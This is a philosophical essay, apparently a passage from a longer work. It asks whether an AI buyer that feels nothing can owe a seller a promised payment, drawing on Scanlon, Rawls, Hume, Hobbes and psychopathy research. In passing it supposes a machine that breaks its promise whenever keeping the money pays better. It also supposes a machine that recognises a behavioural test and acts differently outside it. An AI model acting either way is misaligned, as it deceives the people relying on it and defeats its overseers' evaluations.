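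Moral understanding requires an agent to grasp why reasons count, as well as to weigh them correctly. Semler takes a list of the abilities involved from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. To test for these abilities, one could ask the machine why it should pay a seller who can no longer reach it, then change the details and ask again.

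Her critics say that all this must develop from some felt experience. Semler doubts that the experience is what provides the understanding. Having been sad does not teach anyone what depression is like, and people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what it feels. A man whose friend betrays him learns something about disloyalty, but he already knew enough to avoid being disloyal. Since everyone in these examples is conscious, she admits that her claim is partly speculative, and she argues only that her critics must explain why nothing but felt experience is enough. That seems harder to explain for promises than for pain, because they would have to name a fact about an unpaid debt that only those who have suffered can appreciate.

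### Owing without being to blame

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) separates owing something from being open to blame, which have so far gone together. A "deontic" moral agent can act in ways that are morally wrong, which requires only the capacity to act and some moral concepts. A "responsible" moral agent can also be to blame for its wrongs, which further requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

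Her examples of agents who can do wrong but are not responsible include Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills without meaning to and only dimly senses that he has done something bad. We also call it wrong when a child punches a classmate, and not just to educate the child. A giraffe that took a bank's money, however, would not have stolen it, because giraffes have no concept of stealing.

Semler supports the distinction with ordinary excuses. A man who is coerced into taking a colleague's dog has done wrong but is not responsible. She infers that there could be agents who do wrong but are never responsible for it. One might object that excuses are exceptions, and that only agents who are responsible in general can do wrong. She answers that this would make the simpler capacity to do wrong depend on the more sophisticated capacity to be responsible.

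A deeper objection draws on the view, held by Stephen Darwall and some other philosophers, that an obligation is something others have the authority to hold us to. On this view, if nobody could ever be to blame for breaching a supposed obligation, it would not be an obligation. Molina's description of the promisee as someone who may fittingly blame the promisor after a breach suggests a similar view. But the seller, as promisee, can also demand the 60, refuse a lesser offer, or release the machine from the debt, all without resentment. These powers seem enough to make sense of a debt without blame.

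Promises raise a problem of their own here, which Semler's examples do not bring out. The child who punches a classmate does wrong, but the same child could sign for a loan and owe nothing, because the common law lets minors out of most contracts. The duty not to punch exists anyway, and the child only has to be capable of breaking it. The duty to repay comes into existence only if the child has the power to create it, and we deny that power to people who do not understand well enough what they are taking on. The debtor in a coma owes money because he was competent when he borrowed it. A machine that was only a deontic agent might therefore wrong the seller by smashing the goods, and yet be unable to bind itself to pay for them. (It might still owe something for having them. Minors who buy necessities must pay a reasonable price.)

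An agent could then owe the 60 without being to blame for withholding it, but this is most likely if it understood the promise when it made it and lost control afterwards. Suppose the machine's owner retrains it overnight so that it no longer gives the debt any weight. If it is still the same agent, it still owes the money, but the owner is to blame.

Semler would not say that today's chatbots are in this position, because she argues in her thesis, finished in January 2025, that existing AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so cannot act in the relevant sense. If that is still true, a chatbot that fails to do what it said it would do has produced a bad result but has not wronged anyone. Löhr's gap in responsibility would then not arise, because on Semler's account such a gap requires an agent that can do wrong.

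### Psychopaths as a test case

Psychopaths show little guilt, shame or sympathy, but they are not deluded and can often talk fluently about morality. Denham describes one, a successful media figure, who first suspected that he was unusual when he felt nothing at his best friend's funeral. Véliz cites psychopaths to show that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so by the same reasoning sentience is not enough either. Véliz accepts this, since she claims only that sentience is necessary, and she suggests that moral emotions may be necessary too.

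Gary Watson thinks that a psychopath's cruelty is his own, because he can reflect on what he does and endorse it. But holding people accountable means addressing a demand to them, and Watson argues that it makes no sense to address moral demands to someone who cannot recognise that others are entitled to make them. On this view, the seller could call a psychopathic buyer a crook but could not sensibly resent him.

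Watson contrasts psychopaths with Psychlops, an imaginary creature whose only reasons concern the flavour of food. If it kills you, it is ferocious but not malicious. A buyer that only ranks payoffs is much like Psychlops. A language model is more like the psychopath if it haggles, makes excuses and can describe what the seller is counting on.

Scanlon holds that psychopaths can be blameworthy. Someone who knowingly harms another person to get what he wants has in effect judged that the harm is no good reason to stop, and we can blame him for that judgement even if he was never able to make a better one. A buyer who keeps the 60 makes such a judgement about the seller's loss. Dana Nelkin objects that failing to respect people is not the same as showing them disrespect. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys watching other people have a good time. We would not call him kind, since he does nothing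 for their sake, so she sees no reason to call an ordinary psychopath cruel. A defender of Scanlon can reply that we might still be grateful to the first psychopath, and that resenting the ordinary one is no less appropriate.

Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, is closer to Watson. He argues that the blame an action deserves depends on its content, meaning what the agent intended and which considerations he knew of and overrode. He compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who knows the rules of the community she studies but does not think they bind her. When she breaks one, she is not defying a duty she recognises. Levy sets aside her other reasons for not upsetting people, since a psychopath would lack those too. A promisor of this type would know that people disapprove of unpaid debts but would treat the disapproval as a local custom.

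The experiments that Levy discusses are a warning for anyone who tests machines by asking them moral questions. The psychologist James Blair asked prisoners whether various acts would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. Even small children say that hitting would still be wrong but talking in class would not. The psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to answer that everything would still be wrong, possibly to look reformed. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later removed that incentive by telling subjects that exactly half of the acts were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopathy then made no difference to how well people sorted the acts.

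Levy does not accept that this demonstrates moral knowledge, because he thinks subjects in the new task were reporting what most people would think. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the answers, as we would expect if more intelligent subjects had better learned the pattern in how others use moral words. Language models learn from such patterns too. If a model correctly explains why debts must be paid, that is good evidence that it has learned how people talk about debts, but much weaker evidence that it considers itself to have any.

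Levy's argument covers only those parts of morality that depend on causing distress. In studies he cites, psychopaths scored low on concern for harm and fairness but at or near normal levels on authority, loyalty and purity. Keeping promises involves both fairness and loyalty, so it is hard to say how much of it they would understand. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* likewise finds that psychopaths lack moral understanding of core prohibitions, such as those against murder and serious assault. It proposes confining dangerous psychopaths securely for management and treatment, without retribution. Sellers could take a similar attitude to an unaccountable machine, seeing no reason to scold it or to sell to it on credit.

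In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) argues that whether psychopaths are to blame depends largely on whether they fail to share other people's emotions or fail to understand them. He thinks the evidence points to a failure of understanding, which can excuse. Being unmoved by a reason one understands should not excuse, because that would make blame too easy to escape. He then sketches, partly to be contrary, a view on which people are morally responsible for a wrong if they did it intentionally, knew the facts that made it wrong, and had no false belief that would excuse them. Punishment is a separate question, because it is unjust to punish people for what they never had the power to avoid. By this standard, a machine that knew what it had promised and what the seller stood to lose, and kept the money anyway, would be blameworthy whatever it felt. The view suits promises well,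 since the relevant facts are few and easy to know.

Paul Litton questions whether anyone could be fully rational and yet unable to understand moral reasons. He argues that the capacity to govern oneself rationally includes the capacity to understand and act on moral considerations. We should therefore expect someone who cannot understand them to have wider problems with reasoning, and Litton thinks the research on psychopaths supports this. If he is right, a machine that could examine and revise its own aims would be able to understand an obligation whether or not it felt anything, though it could still choose not to fulfill it.

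Those wider problems make psychopaths an imperfect model for a machine. One prisoner's career plans included cooking, surgery, flying and architecture, though he was qualified for none of them. Levy links such cases to poor mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine oneself in the future. He argues that people who lack this ability cannot fully understand what it means to disrupt someone else's plans. Finlay adds that psychopaths have deficits in fear as well as sympathy, and seem to neglect their own future selves much as they neglect other people.

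When a psychopath breaks a promise, it is difficult to tell whether the cause is a lack of guilt or trouble planning ahead. A machine might lack guilt but plan very well. Levy notes that the planning problems may be limited to lower-functioning psychopaths, and those who build successful careers would make a closer comparison to such a machine. But even they enjoy things and feel pain, so they can only show what happens when moral emotions are missing.

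### Companies

Companies do not have these problems with planning. They keep records for decades, and they borrow and repay, yet they feel no guilt. People mean it literally when they say that a bank owes its depositors money, and they would say so even if its entire staff had changed since the deposit. Companies also give a reason to doubt Véliz's claim about punishment. A court can fine a company because the company wants to keep its money, and it could fine a machine that ranks having 100 above having 40 for the same reason.

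Semler acknowledges the obvious objection that companies are made up of people who feel, and notes that consciousness might be necessary because it gives rise to the group agent. Her argument does not rest on companies. She says only that if companies are not moral agents, their lack of consciousness is not the reason.

The people in a company understand its contracts, make sure that someone pays, and may be ashamed if nobody does. A machine could perhaps do all of this except feel ashamed. The shame seems to make little difference to the debt, because a company whose accountants pay suppliers purely out of habit owes them as much as a company with conscientious accountants. Yet the accountants who pay out of habit are still people who could care, and a defender of Véliz can say that this capacity is what matters.

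Suppose a company replaces its employees with software, one at a time, until none are left. It would be strange if its debts lapsed when the last employee retired, but the company took on those debts while it still had people to understand them. Most of us would probably say that it also owes whatever it borrows afterward, although we would be thinking of its owners, who stand to gain or lose and whom a court can reach. Without owners, the company would be like the machine buyer, about which people have no settled intuitions.

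## Scanlon's contractualism and a promisor who feels nothing

When our intuitions don't settle a case, we may still be able to settle it with a theory of promising. Scanlon's theory is convenient for the case of the machine buyer because he derives the duty to keep promises from a principle with explicit conditions, and we can check whether the machine meets each one.

### Principle F

Scanlon (1998), in *What we owe to each other*, treats promise-breaking as one of several ways to wrong people by leading them to expect something. He calls the principle that covers it Principle F, for fidelity. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, discusses a later wording of it. On that wording a promisor must do the act, unless the promisee consents to its omission or something special justifies omitting it, when six things are true:

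1. The promisor, acting freely and understanding the situation well enough (or able to), intentionally leads the promisee to expect the act unless the promisee consents otherwise.
2. The promisor knows that the promisee wants assurance about this.
3. The promisor is trying to give that assurance and has good reason to think the attempt has worked.
4. The promisee knows that the promisor has these beliefs and intentions.
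5. The promisor intends the promisee to know this, and knows that the promisee does.
6. The promisee knows that the promisor has this further knowledge and intention.

The principle's conditions don't include saying the words "I promise." According to van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, promising is one particular way of using the principle, in which the promisor gives assurance by showing that she knows the principle will apply to her. Most statements of intention don't trigger the principle. If a man tells his family that he is going to the hardware store and realises halfway there that he needs the auto parts shop, he is free to change course, because nobody wanted assurance that he would go to the hardware store and he was not trying to give any.

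Principle F is stricter than Scanlon's other principles about expectations. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out that those principles let people off if they warn the other party in time or make good the loss. In the sale, if the machine only had to cover the seller's loss, it could send him the 40 that the goods cost him, but under Principle F it must send 60.

Scanlon supports the stricter duty with the case of a man who asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently if you had refused, so he loses nothing by relying on you, but you would still wrong him by telling the story.

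### Why nobody could reasonably reject it

The case for Principle F starts from the promisee's interest in assurance. Thomsen imagines a mother who asks her elder son to promise to look out for his brother while the two travel abroad for a week. She would like some peace of mind, but she mostly wants the younger boy to be safe. The seller likewise wants the 60 itself more than he wants to feel confident of getting it.

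The opposing consideration is the burden on promisors, which Scanlon thinks is slight because anyone who does not want to be bound can say "this is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind". Someone who gives no such warning has little reason to complain about having to perform. Promisors also benefit from the principle, since it lets them bind themselves when they want others to rely on them.

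In the sale, if the machine warned the seller that it might change its mind, the seller would keep the goods and the machine would lose its gain of 40. But the machine can get the 40 by promising and then paying. Principle F takes away only the chance to end up with 100 at the seller's expense.

Payment moves 60 from one party to the other, so each is 60 worse off under the rule the other would prefer. The amounts therefore do not show whose objection is stronger. The seller's is stronger because the machine chose its burden and could have avoided it by staying silent, whereas the seller could not avoid his loss once he had handed over the goods.

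Contractualists also restrict what counts as an objection. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) summarizes Scanlon's restrictions. Reasons for rejecting a principle must be personal (they concern what the principle does to somebody), individual (they do not add up the interests of many people) and generic (they are available to anyone in the same position). So a million machines that would each like to keep 60 have no stronger objection than one machine, and this machine cannot object that it has an unusually good use for the money.

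### The machine buyer, condition by condition

Nobody forces the machine to buy, and it writes that it will pay 60 tomorrow to make the seller expect the money. This satisfies condition 1 if the machine can have intentions. The machine knows that the seller wants assurance (condition 2), because he said he is leaving and asked how he will get paid. It chooses its words to reassure him, and when he hands over the goods, it has good evidence that they worked (condition 3). Condition 5 adds an intention about what the seller knows. Tiehen would deny that a language model could have such an intention, because he thinks it has no grasp of other minds, but his objection is not about feelings.

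The closest thing to a feeling in the list is the wish for assurance, which belongs to the promisee. The "adequate understanding" in condition 1 doesn't require feeling either, though a defender of Véliz could argue that it does. The condition requires only that the machine understand its own situation, and it can know the facts of a sale without ever having been in pain.

Conditions 4 and 6 cause more trouble because they require the seller to *know* that the machine has certain beliefs and intentions. Two people satisfy these conditions without noticing, because each assumes the other is much like himself. A seller who thinks the machine is an elaborate autocomplete lacks this knowledge, even if he is wrong. So does a seller who attributes intentions to a program that has none, because nobody can know what is false. On a strict reading, then, Principle F binds a machine only if it has these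 beliefs and intentions and people are in a position to know that it does. Experts disagree so much about machine minds that this could rule out most machine promises today. One could instead require only that the seller can reasonably treat the machine as having intentions, as he might when he negotiates the price with it. That would preserve the purpose of the knowledge requirement, which is that everything should be in the open between the two parties.

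### A debtor that nobody can wrong

Contractualism judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, so it matters who counts as "anyone". Scanlon considers several groups, each narrower than the last and contained within it. The first includes everything for which things can go better or worse. The second includes beings that are conscious and can feel pain. The third includes beings that can hold judgment-sensitive attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, that respond to what their holder takes to be good reasons. The fourth includes beings that can reason about morality.

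Scanlon's contractualism is mainly about beings with judgment-sensitive attitudes. For other creatures that feel pain, he leaves room for an imaginary trustee who objects on their behalf. Elmore argues that this is too narrow and treats animals badly. In a 1982 essay, Scanlon said explicitly that we can justify ourselves to a being only if there is something it is like to be that being. A machine or zombie without experiences would fail this requirement, even if it reasoned flawlessly about debts.

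These tests determine whom one can wrong. To do wrong, an agent must instead be able to understand principles and act on them. On Scanlon's account, a machine might therefore owe things to people even though nobody could owe it anything.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe a similar division in John Rawls's work. Rawls attributes two "moral powers" to citizens, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. A sense of justice enables an agent to justify its conduct to others. A conception of the good gives others a reason to justify their conduct to the agent, because they can help or hinder its aims. An agent with only a sense of justice would have no aims of its own for others to affect.

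One might suspect that a debt owed by an agent without feelings is a sham. If the machine can never object, nobody has to weigh its burdens, and Principle F becomes even harder to reject. But a principle requiring the machine to give its goods to anyone who asks also becomes harder to reject. If the machine already owed everybody everything, a promise could not add to its duties.

I think other people can still object. If a passer-by asks the machine for the 60, the seller can object that he handed over his goods because the machine assured him of that money, and the passer-by has no comparable objection. The promise would then determine which of several people the machine must serve, much as a trustee's commitments determine how she may use money that is not hers.

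This arrangement is awkward for trade, because the machine could buy on credit but would be foolish to give credit to others. If the machine paid for goods in advance, for example, the seller could keep both the money and the goods without wronging it, though he might wrong its owner.

Marcos‐Vidal, Marchesi and Wykowska deliberately adopt this one-sided arrangement in a recent model that treats artificial systems as moral agents with obligations to humans. The system estimates how much each affected person cares about the norms that an action would break, and it learns from human feedback. They leave open that a later version of this "social contract" could also protect the machines.

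Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme give a more detailed framework, designed for home assistants and social robots. It takes a list of affected agents and a list of values. For each agent and value, it records how strongly the facts promote or violate that value, and discards any effect below the threshold at which that agent cares. Each remaining reason becomes a separate argument for or against the action, made on behalf of one individual. The arguments then attack each other, and the stronger ones defeat the weaker, regardless of how many are on each side.

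In the sale, the seller's argument for payment would be that not paying him takes his property. There is an opposing argument, about the machine's loss of 60, only if the designer put the machine on the list of agents. Either way, the calculation involves no feelings. But it yields only a verdict, and a machine could compute that it ought to pay and then not pay. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin assess a related approach, in which a reasoner uses shortcuts to approximate what the affected parties would agree to. They recommend a version centred on impartial deliberation, both for choosing principles for AI systems and for guiding how those systems reason.

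### The circle

Principle F has a well-known difficulty, which is worse for machines than for people. Suppose Ann promises to mow Bob's lawn. According to Scanlon, she must mow it because Bob expects her to, but Bob expects her to because he thinks she must.

Kolodny and Wallace (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, turned this into a careful argument. Applied to the sale, the steps are:

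1. The seller can get assurance from Principle F only if the principle already obliges the machine to pay.
2. The principle obliges the machine to pay only if condition 1 holds, so that the seller expects payment.
3. The seller must therefore already have his assurance from some other source.

Scanlon anticipated this problem. He replied that it is already wrong, independently of Principle F, to try to make people expect something that one does not intend to do. If the seller believes that the buyer takes this wrong seriously, he can infer that the buyer would not say "I will pay" without a settled intention to pay. The seller then expects payment, so Principle F applies.

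Critics answer that an honest intention is not enough to provide assurance. Thomsen reports an example from the legal philosopher Michael Pratt, in which Tyler tells Jenny that he fully intends to drive her home tomorrow but may have to leave early. Jenny can be sure that Tyler means what he says, but she still has no assurance of a ride. Kolodny and Wallace use Hume's example of two farmers. One would help his neighbour with today's harvest in return for help tomorrow, but he knows that by then the neighbour will have nothing left to gain. The neighbour may sincerely intend to help and later reasonably reconsider. The machine buyer is in the neighbour's position, but owes money instead of help with a harvest.

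With human strangers, the seller can assume that most people have some conscience. Scanlon's reply and the attempts to repair it rely on that assumption. Thomsen's repair appeals to the promisor's moral regard for what the promisee expects. Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, suggests that accepting a promise partly consists in intending that the promisor perform it, and that people who intend something believe it will happen. The promisee's acceptance would then supply the missing expectation. But Roth says that the promisee's assurance also depends on how seriously the promisor takes obligations. If the seller knows only that the machine ranks 100 above 40, he has no reason to think it takes obligations seriously.

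If the seller cannot expect payment, condition 1 fails, and the machine does not owe him the money under Principle F. A machine could therefore escape the duty by being known not to care about duties. Scanlon accepts the parallel result for people. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, notes that Scanlon concedes that Principle F does not oblige an unreliable friend, like the one in Liberman's example, to repay a loan, though some other principle might, as with the minors who must pay a reasonable price for necessities. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but still thinks that his theory needs changing, because it implies that some people cannot make binding promises when they clearly can.

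Van Roojen thinks the circle is harmless. He and his partner once lost each other while driving separately, before most people had mobile phones. Both phoned van Roojen's parents, about five minutes apart. Calling made sense for each of them only because it made sense for the other. Thomas Schelling found the same pattern when he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place. Most chose Grand Central Station. In such cases a weak initial reason is enough, because each person's confidence strengthens the other's. For promises, van Roojen thinks the weak initial reason is that people usually tell the truth about their intentions.

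Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance that a buyer would pay even if nobody expected it to, and that each percentage point of expectation adds 0.6 points to that chance because the buyer cares about not letting down people it has assured. A seller who starts with an expectation of 30% can work out that the chance must then be 48%. An expectation of 48% raises the chance to 59%, and so on up to 75%, where the expectation equals the chance. That is more than the two-thirds the seller needs. But if the buyer does not care about letting people down, expectation adds nothing and the chance stays at 30%.

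The New York case also differs from the sale because both people in it still want to meet when they set out. The machine and the seller both want the seller to feel assured today, but tomorrow the machine would do better by keeping the money. Van Roojen's loop can sustain a promise through that change only if the promisor gives the duty some weight. His reply may well save Scanlon's account of promises between ordinary people, but it does not help a seller facing a machine whose motives are unknown.

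Passi offers another solution. He thinks that a promisor instead assures the promisee that he will be *wronging* her if he doesn't perform. In his example, an artist's unreliable friend Abe promises to help install a painting. The artist accepts but doesn't believe that Abe will come. Later Abe starts to seem dependable, and the artist stops looking for other help. Passi argues that Abe owed the artist his help from the start. Likewise, a seller could accept the machine's promise while doubting that it will pay, and the machine would still owe him the money. This account also risks being circular, if the machine would be wronging the seller only because he believes so. But van Roojen's answer works better for this circle than for Scanlon's, because the seller does not have to predict what the machine will do.

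I find Passi's view more plausible than Scanlon's on this point, since a bad reputation should not cancel a debt. Its drawback is that the seller could have a valid claim to 60 that he would be unwise to rely on, so a sensible seller would keep his goods.

### Rawls and the practice of promising

Kolodny and Wallace avoid the circularity by drawing on Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls derives the duty to keep promises from a principle of fairness, which requires people who voluntarily take advantage of a just practice to do their part in it. Promising is such a practice, and people trust someone who says "I promise" only because so many others have kept their word. A promisor who makes a promise and then breaks it is free riding on the practice. Kolodny and Wallace think that this duty gives promisees their initial reason to expect performance, and that Principle F then adds a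 duty owed to the promisee in particular.

Rawls's argument fits the machine buyer well. People made promises credible over centuries without the machine's help, and the machine uses that credibility to obtain goods worth 100 to it. Breaking its promise would be unfair whether or not it enjoys the goods. The unfairness also does not depend on what this particular seller expects, so the machine cannot escape the duty by having a bad reputation.

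The practice does much less to assure the seller. That people generally keep promises is a reason to expect payment only from someone who follows the rules of the practice, and the seller does not yet know whether the machine follows them or is a free rider. So the hybrid theory can explain why the machine owes something even when nobody trusts it, but it cannot create the trust.

Scanlon's main objection to practice theories is that they imply that the duty to keep a promise is owed to the wrong people. Passi points out that the hybrid theory has the same defect whenever Principle F does not apply. An untrusted machine would owe its 60 to everyone who takes part in the practice of promising.

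Scanlon also thinks that promises can bind without any practice. In an example of his that Liberman recounts, two strangers from different societies are on opposite sides of a river. Each has a hunting weapon that landed on the other's bank, and they manage to agree on an exchange. Van Roojen adds that practice theories are circular too. If promises bind only once the practice exists, the first people to keep their promises were mistaken in thinking they had to, and the practice grew out of their mistake. Two machines that made a deal in their own language, with no history of such deals, would be in the same position as those first promisors.

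### Persons who are not sentient

Rawls's principle of fairness binds participants in a cooperative scheme, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that machines could be participants. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that having the two moral powers to the required minimum is necessary and sufficient for full membership in society in questions of justice. He does not mention sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires it, and that a machine with both would be a person. Others would then owe it justice, and the previous arrangement would no longer be one-sided.

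The difficult part of the first power is that citizens must act *from* principles of justice and not merely in line with them, which sounds like a requirement about their feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace the distinction to Rawls's worry about citizens who follow fair rules while it suits them and stop as soon as the balance of power shifts. On this reading, the problem with such people is that nobody can count on them when circumstances change. Acting from a principle means being disposed to follow it even when breaking it would be to one's advantage. Training might give a machine such a disposition without giving it any feelings.

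Their account suggests testing the machine buyer by running the same sale many times, sometimes with a seller who can take it to court and sometimes with one who will never contact it again, to see whether it pays both. Nobody can do this with a human buyer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a machine might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

For the second power, they consider an artist who is devoted to his work and indifferent to whether he is happy. His conception of the good makes no reference to how his life feels. A machine that wanted to advance some science could have a conception like this too, and it could use money to buy computing power. Merely ranking 100 above 40 would presumably not count as a conception of the good, because such a conception involves values that the agent can revise and that give its choices some point.

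They do not believe current AI systems have either power, and they think developers would have to build both in deliberately. They also stress persistence. A program that runs for a few minutes might conceivably be sentient, but they doubt it could be a person, since persons hold to their commitments over time.

Their list of mechanisms that could take the place of conscience is too broad because it includes software that monitors an agent and blocks any action that breaks the rules. If such a filter stops the buyer from keeping the money, the seller gets paid, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer acted from a principle, just as a cashier is not honest merely because he cannot open the till. A disposition that is part of the agent's own deliberation would be a better substitute for conscience.

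The argument also doesn't refute Véliz's claim that moral understanding requires feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar refuse to add a requirement of sentience, relying on Rawls's aim of finding a conception of the person that citizens with very different philosophies could accept. Véliz's claim is just the kind of contested doctrine that Rawls kept out of politics. They therefore offer a reason for public institutions to treat a suitably built machine as a party that can have duties and claims. They expect those duties and claims to differ from ours, because machines differ from people in what makes them the same individual over time and in what they need to go on existing. For example, if a machine that owes money is copied twice, its creditor would need to know which of the three owes the debt.

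### Reasons for an agent that does not care

Suppose the machine does owe the 60. Whether the machine itself has a reason to pay depends on a dispute between Scanlon and the British philosopher Bernard Williams.

Williams argued in 1979 that people have a reason to do something only if they could come to be motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from motives they already have. Such reasoning can correct mistaken beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin has no reason to drink it. But it has to start from something the person cares about. Williams uses a Henry James story in which a family insists that Owen Wingrave has a reason to join the army because all his forebears did. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks the family may want Owen to enlist and may think badly of him if he doesn't, but are wrong to say he has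 a reason to.

The machine buyer is like Owen. Its only motive is to end up with more. Even if it had no false beliefs about the seller, the goods or the meaning of promises, it would still conclude tomorrow that keeping the 60 is better. If Williams is right, it has no reason to pay.

Scanlon denies that reasons come from desires. On his view, a fact can count in favour of doing something whether or not the agent is disposed to care, and an agent who doesn't see this is missing something. He discusses another of Williams's examples, a man who treats his wife badly and is unmoved by anything anyone says. Williams would call the man brutal and inconsiderate but would not say that he has a reason to be nicer. Scanlon replies that these criticisms already imply that the man fails to respond to reasons he has. He is willing to blame psychopaths on the same grounds. He does not call the man irrational,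 because he keeps that word for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgements about reasons. A machine could therefore be consistent and still overlook a reason to pay.

This dispute determines whether the machine is bound from its own point of view. On Scanlon's view, the machine has a reason to pay its debt, even if it never recognizes that reason. On Williams's view, the seller and everyone else can rightly judge that the machine violates a standard, but the machine itself has no reason to pay.

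Neither view makes feelings essential. The motives Williams had in mind include patterns of emotional reaction, but also loyalties, projects and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. If a developer trained the machine to give weight to its commitments, the machine would have a reason to pay in Williams's sense, even if it felt nothing. A rich human heir who felt strongly about everything except his creditors might have no such reason. For Scanlon, feelings matter even less, because a rational agent who judges that it has a reason to pay can come to intend to pay without any further desire.

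Machines expose a weak point in Scanlon's position, however. An essay in Politika observes that a moral theory has to show why we should care about its principles. In the words of Nagel's review, Scanlon's answer is that morality aims at "a certain kind of relation with our fellow human beings", in which we can justify our conduct to each other. People who lose that relation lose something important to them. It is less clear what a machine would lose if nothing can be good or bad for it.

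Scanlon could say that the relation is worth having whether or not one benefits from it, just as people have reason to preserve a forest they will never visit. This is coherent but harder to believe of an agent that could not benefit from anything. His argument for Principle F does not depend on this position. It compares what the seller and the buyer could each object to, so it supports the claim that the machine owes the money even if Williams is right about reasons. If Williams is right, anyone who wants the machine to have its own reason to pay must find that reason in its existing aims or give it different ones.

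## Self-interest, and what feelings add to it

The machine's existing aims may give it a reason to pay more often than a single sale suggests. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume both thought that self-interest leads people to keep most of their promises. Hobbes also wrote about a character in almost the same position as the machine.

### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes a "Foole" who has told himself that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone has to look after his own survival and contentment. Why should a man keep his side of a covenant if he already has what he wanted from it and keeping it would only leave him worse off?

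Hobbes sets aside covenants that neither party has begun to perform. Where no government can enforce them, they become void as soon as either party reasonably suspects the other, because whoever performs first "does but betray himselfe to his enemy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But the suspicion has to come from something new, since a danger that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing. The machine cannot use this exception, because the seller has already handed over the goods.

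Hobbes replies to the Foole that breaking a promise is imprudent. A reckless act may turn out well by luck, so we should judge a breach by what the promisor could foresee. He can foresee that nobody survives alone in a dangerous world, and that people who band together for protection will not knowingly admit someone who thinks it reasonable to cheat his helpers. They might admit him by mistake, but he cannot count on that.

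If exclusion from all future trade would cost the machine 3,000, a 2% chance of exclusion would cost it 60 on average, as much as paying the seller. Hobbes's reply therefore doesn't require breaches to be discovered often, as long as the consequences are severe when they are. The reply is weaker against a Foole who keeps his opinions to himself and cheats only strangers who are about to leave for good.

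The machine can multiply the size of a loss by its probability, so it does not need the fear that Hobbes relied on to make people keep their promises. It would also lack the anger and ambition that he thought lead people to break their word, although preferring a payoff of 100 to one of 40 can lead it to break a promise much as greed would.

### Hume's two stages

Hume also begins with interest, which he calls the first obligation to keep promises. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), a person who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure". Everyone can see that such arrangements benefit them all, and that the others see it too, so each does his part, confident that the rest will do theirs. This can work even if nobody cares about anybody else.

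In Hume's account, a "sentiment of morals" later adds a new obligation. People come to disapprove of promise-breaking even when it does not affect them, because they sympathise with the public interest. Education and politicians strengthen this feeling. Hume thought that people in large societies easily lose sight of their own interest in the rules of justice, since a single breach does little visible damage.

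If moral obligation depends on a sentiment, it matters whose sentiment it is. Hume writes that when the neglect of an action displeases "us" in a certain way, we say that we have an obligation to perform it. If "us" meant the promisor, neither the machine nor a callous swindler would owe anything. Hume's remarks about parents suggest instead that a father's duty depends on how people in general feel about neglected children. He thinks that nobody could have a duty to care for children if no human being were naturally inclined to, but he does not say that a father who lacks the inclination is free of the duty. Elsewhere he says that someone who lacks a common virtuous motive may hate himself for it, and may do the right thing anyway from a sense of duty.

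On this reading, the machine can owe the 60 because onlookers would disapprove if it kept the money. But they do not blame everything that does harm. Hume points out that nobody accuses an oak sapling of ingratitude when it overshadows and kills its parent tree. For him, an action deserves blame only as a sign of something lasting in the agent's character. The machine is a better target for blame than the sapling because it keeps the money out of a settled preference that would lead it to do the same again. On Hume's theory, its obligation depends on whether people would still disapprove once they understood how it works, which is an empirical question. In a universe where nobody had ever felt anything, two machines could have an interest in keeping their agreements but would have no moral obligation to keep them.

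The machine would still lack the motive that the sentiment provides. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is generally the best policy but quietly makes exceptions when he expects to profit. Hume admits that such a man is hard to answer with an argument. If the knave feels no revulsion at the thought of cheating, Hume adds, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue. The machine buyer cannot feel that revulsion, so its honesty depends on how often it could profit by cheating.

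### The same sale every month

Suppose the seller stays and offers the machine the same goods on the same terms every month. If the machine ever fails to pay, he never deals with it again. Let the discount factor, *d*, be the value to the machine of a gain next month, as a fraction of the value of the same gain now. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next sale.

A machine that always pays gains 40 every month, which is worth

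40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² + … = 40/(1 − *d*).

A machine that breaks its promise gains 100 once and nothing afterwards. Paying every time is worth 40/(1 − *d*), which is at least 100 when *d* is at least 0.6. If the machine does not discount future gains, *d* is the chance of another sale, and a chance of 0.6 means an average of two and a half sales in total.

The seller can lower this threshold by lowering his price. At a price of *P*, the machine gains 100 − *P* from each sale, and paying is at least as good as not paying when *d* is at least *P*/100. A seller who thought *d* was only 0.5 could still sell at 50 and gain 10 each time. He would lose money below 40, which is what the goods cost him, so no price works if *d* is less than 0.4.

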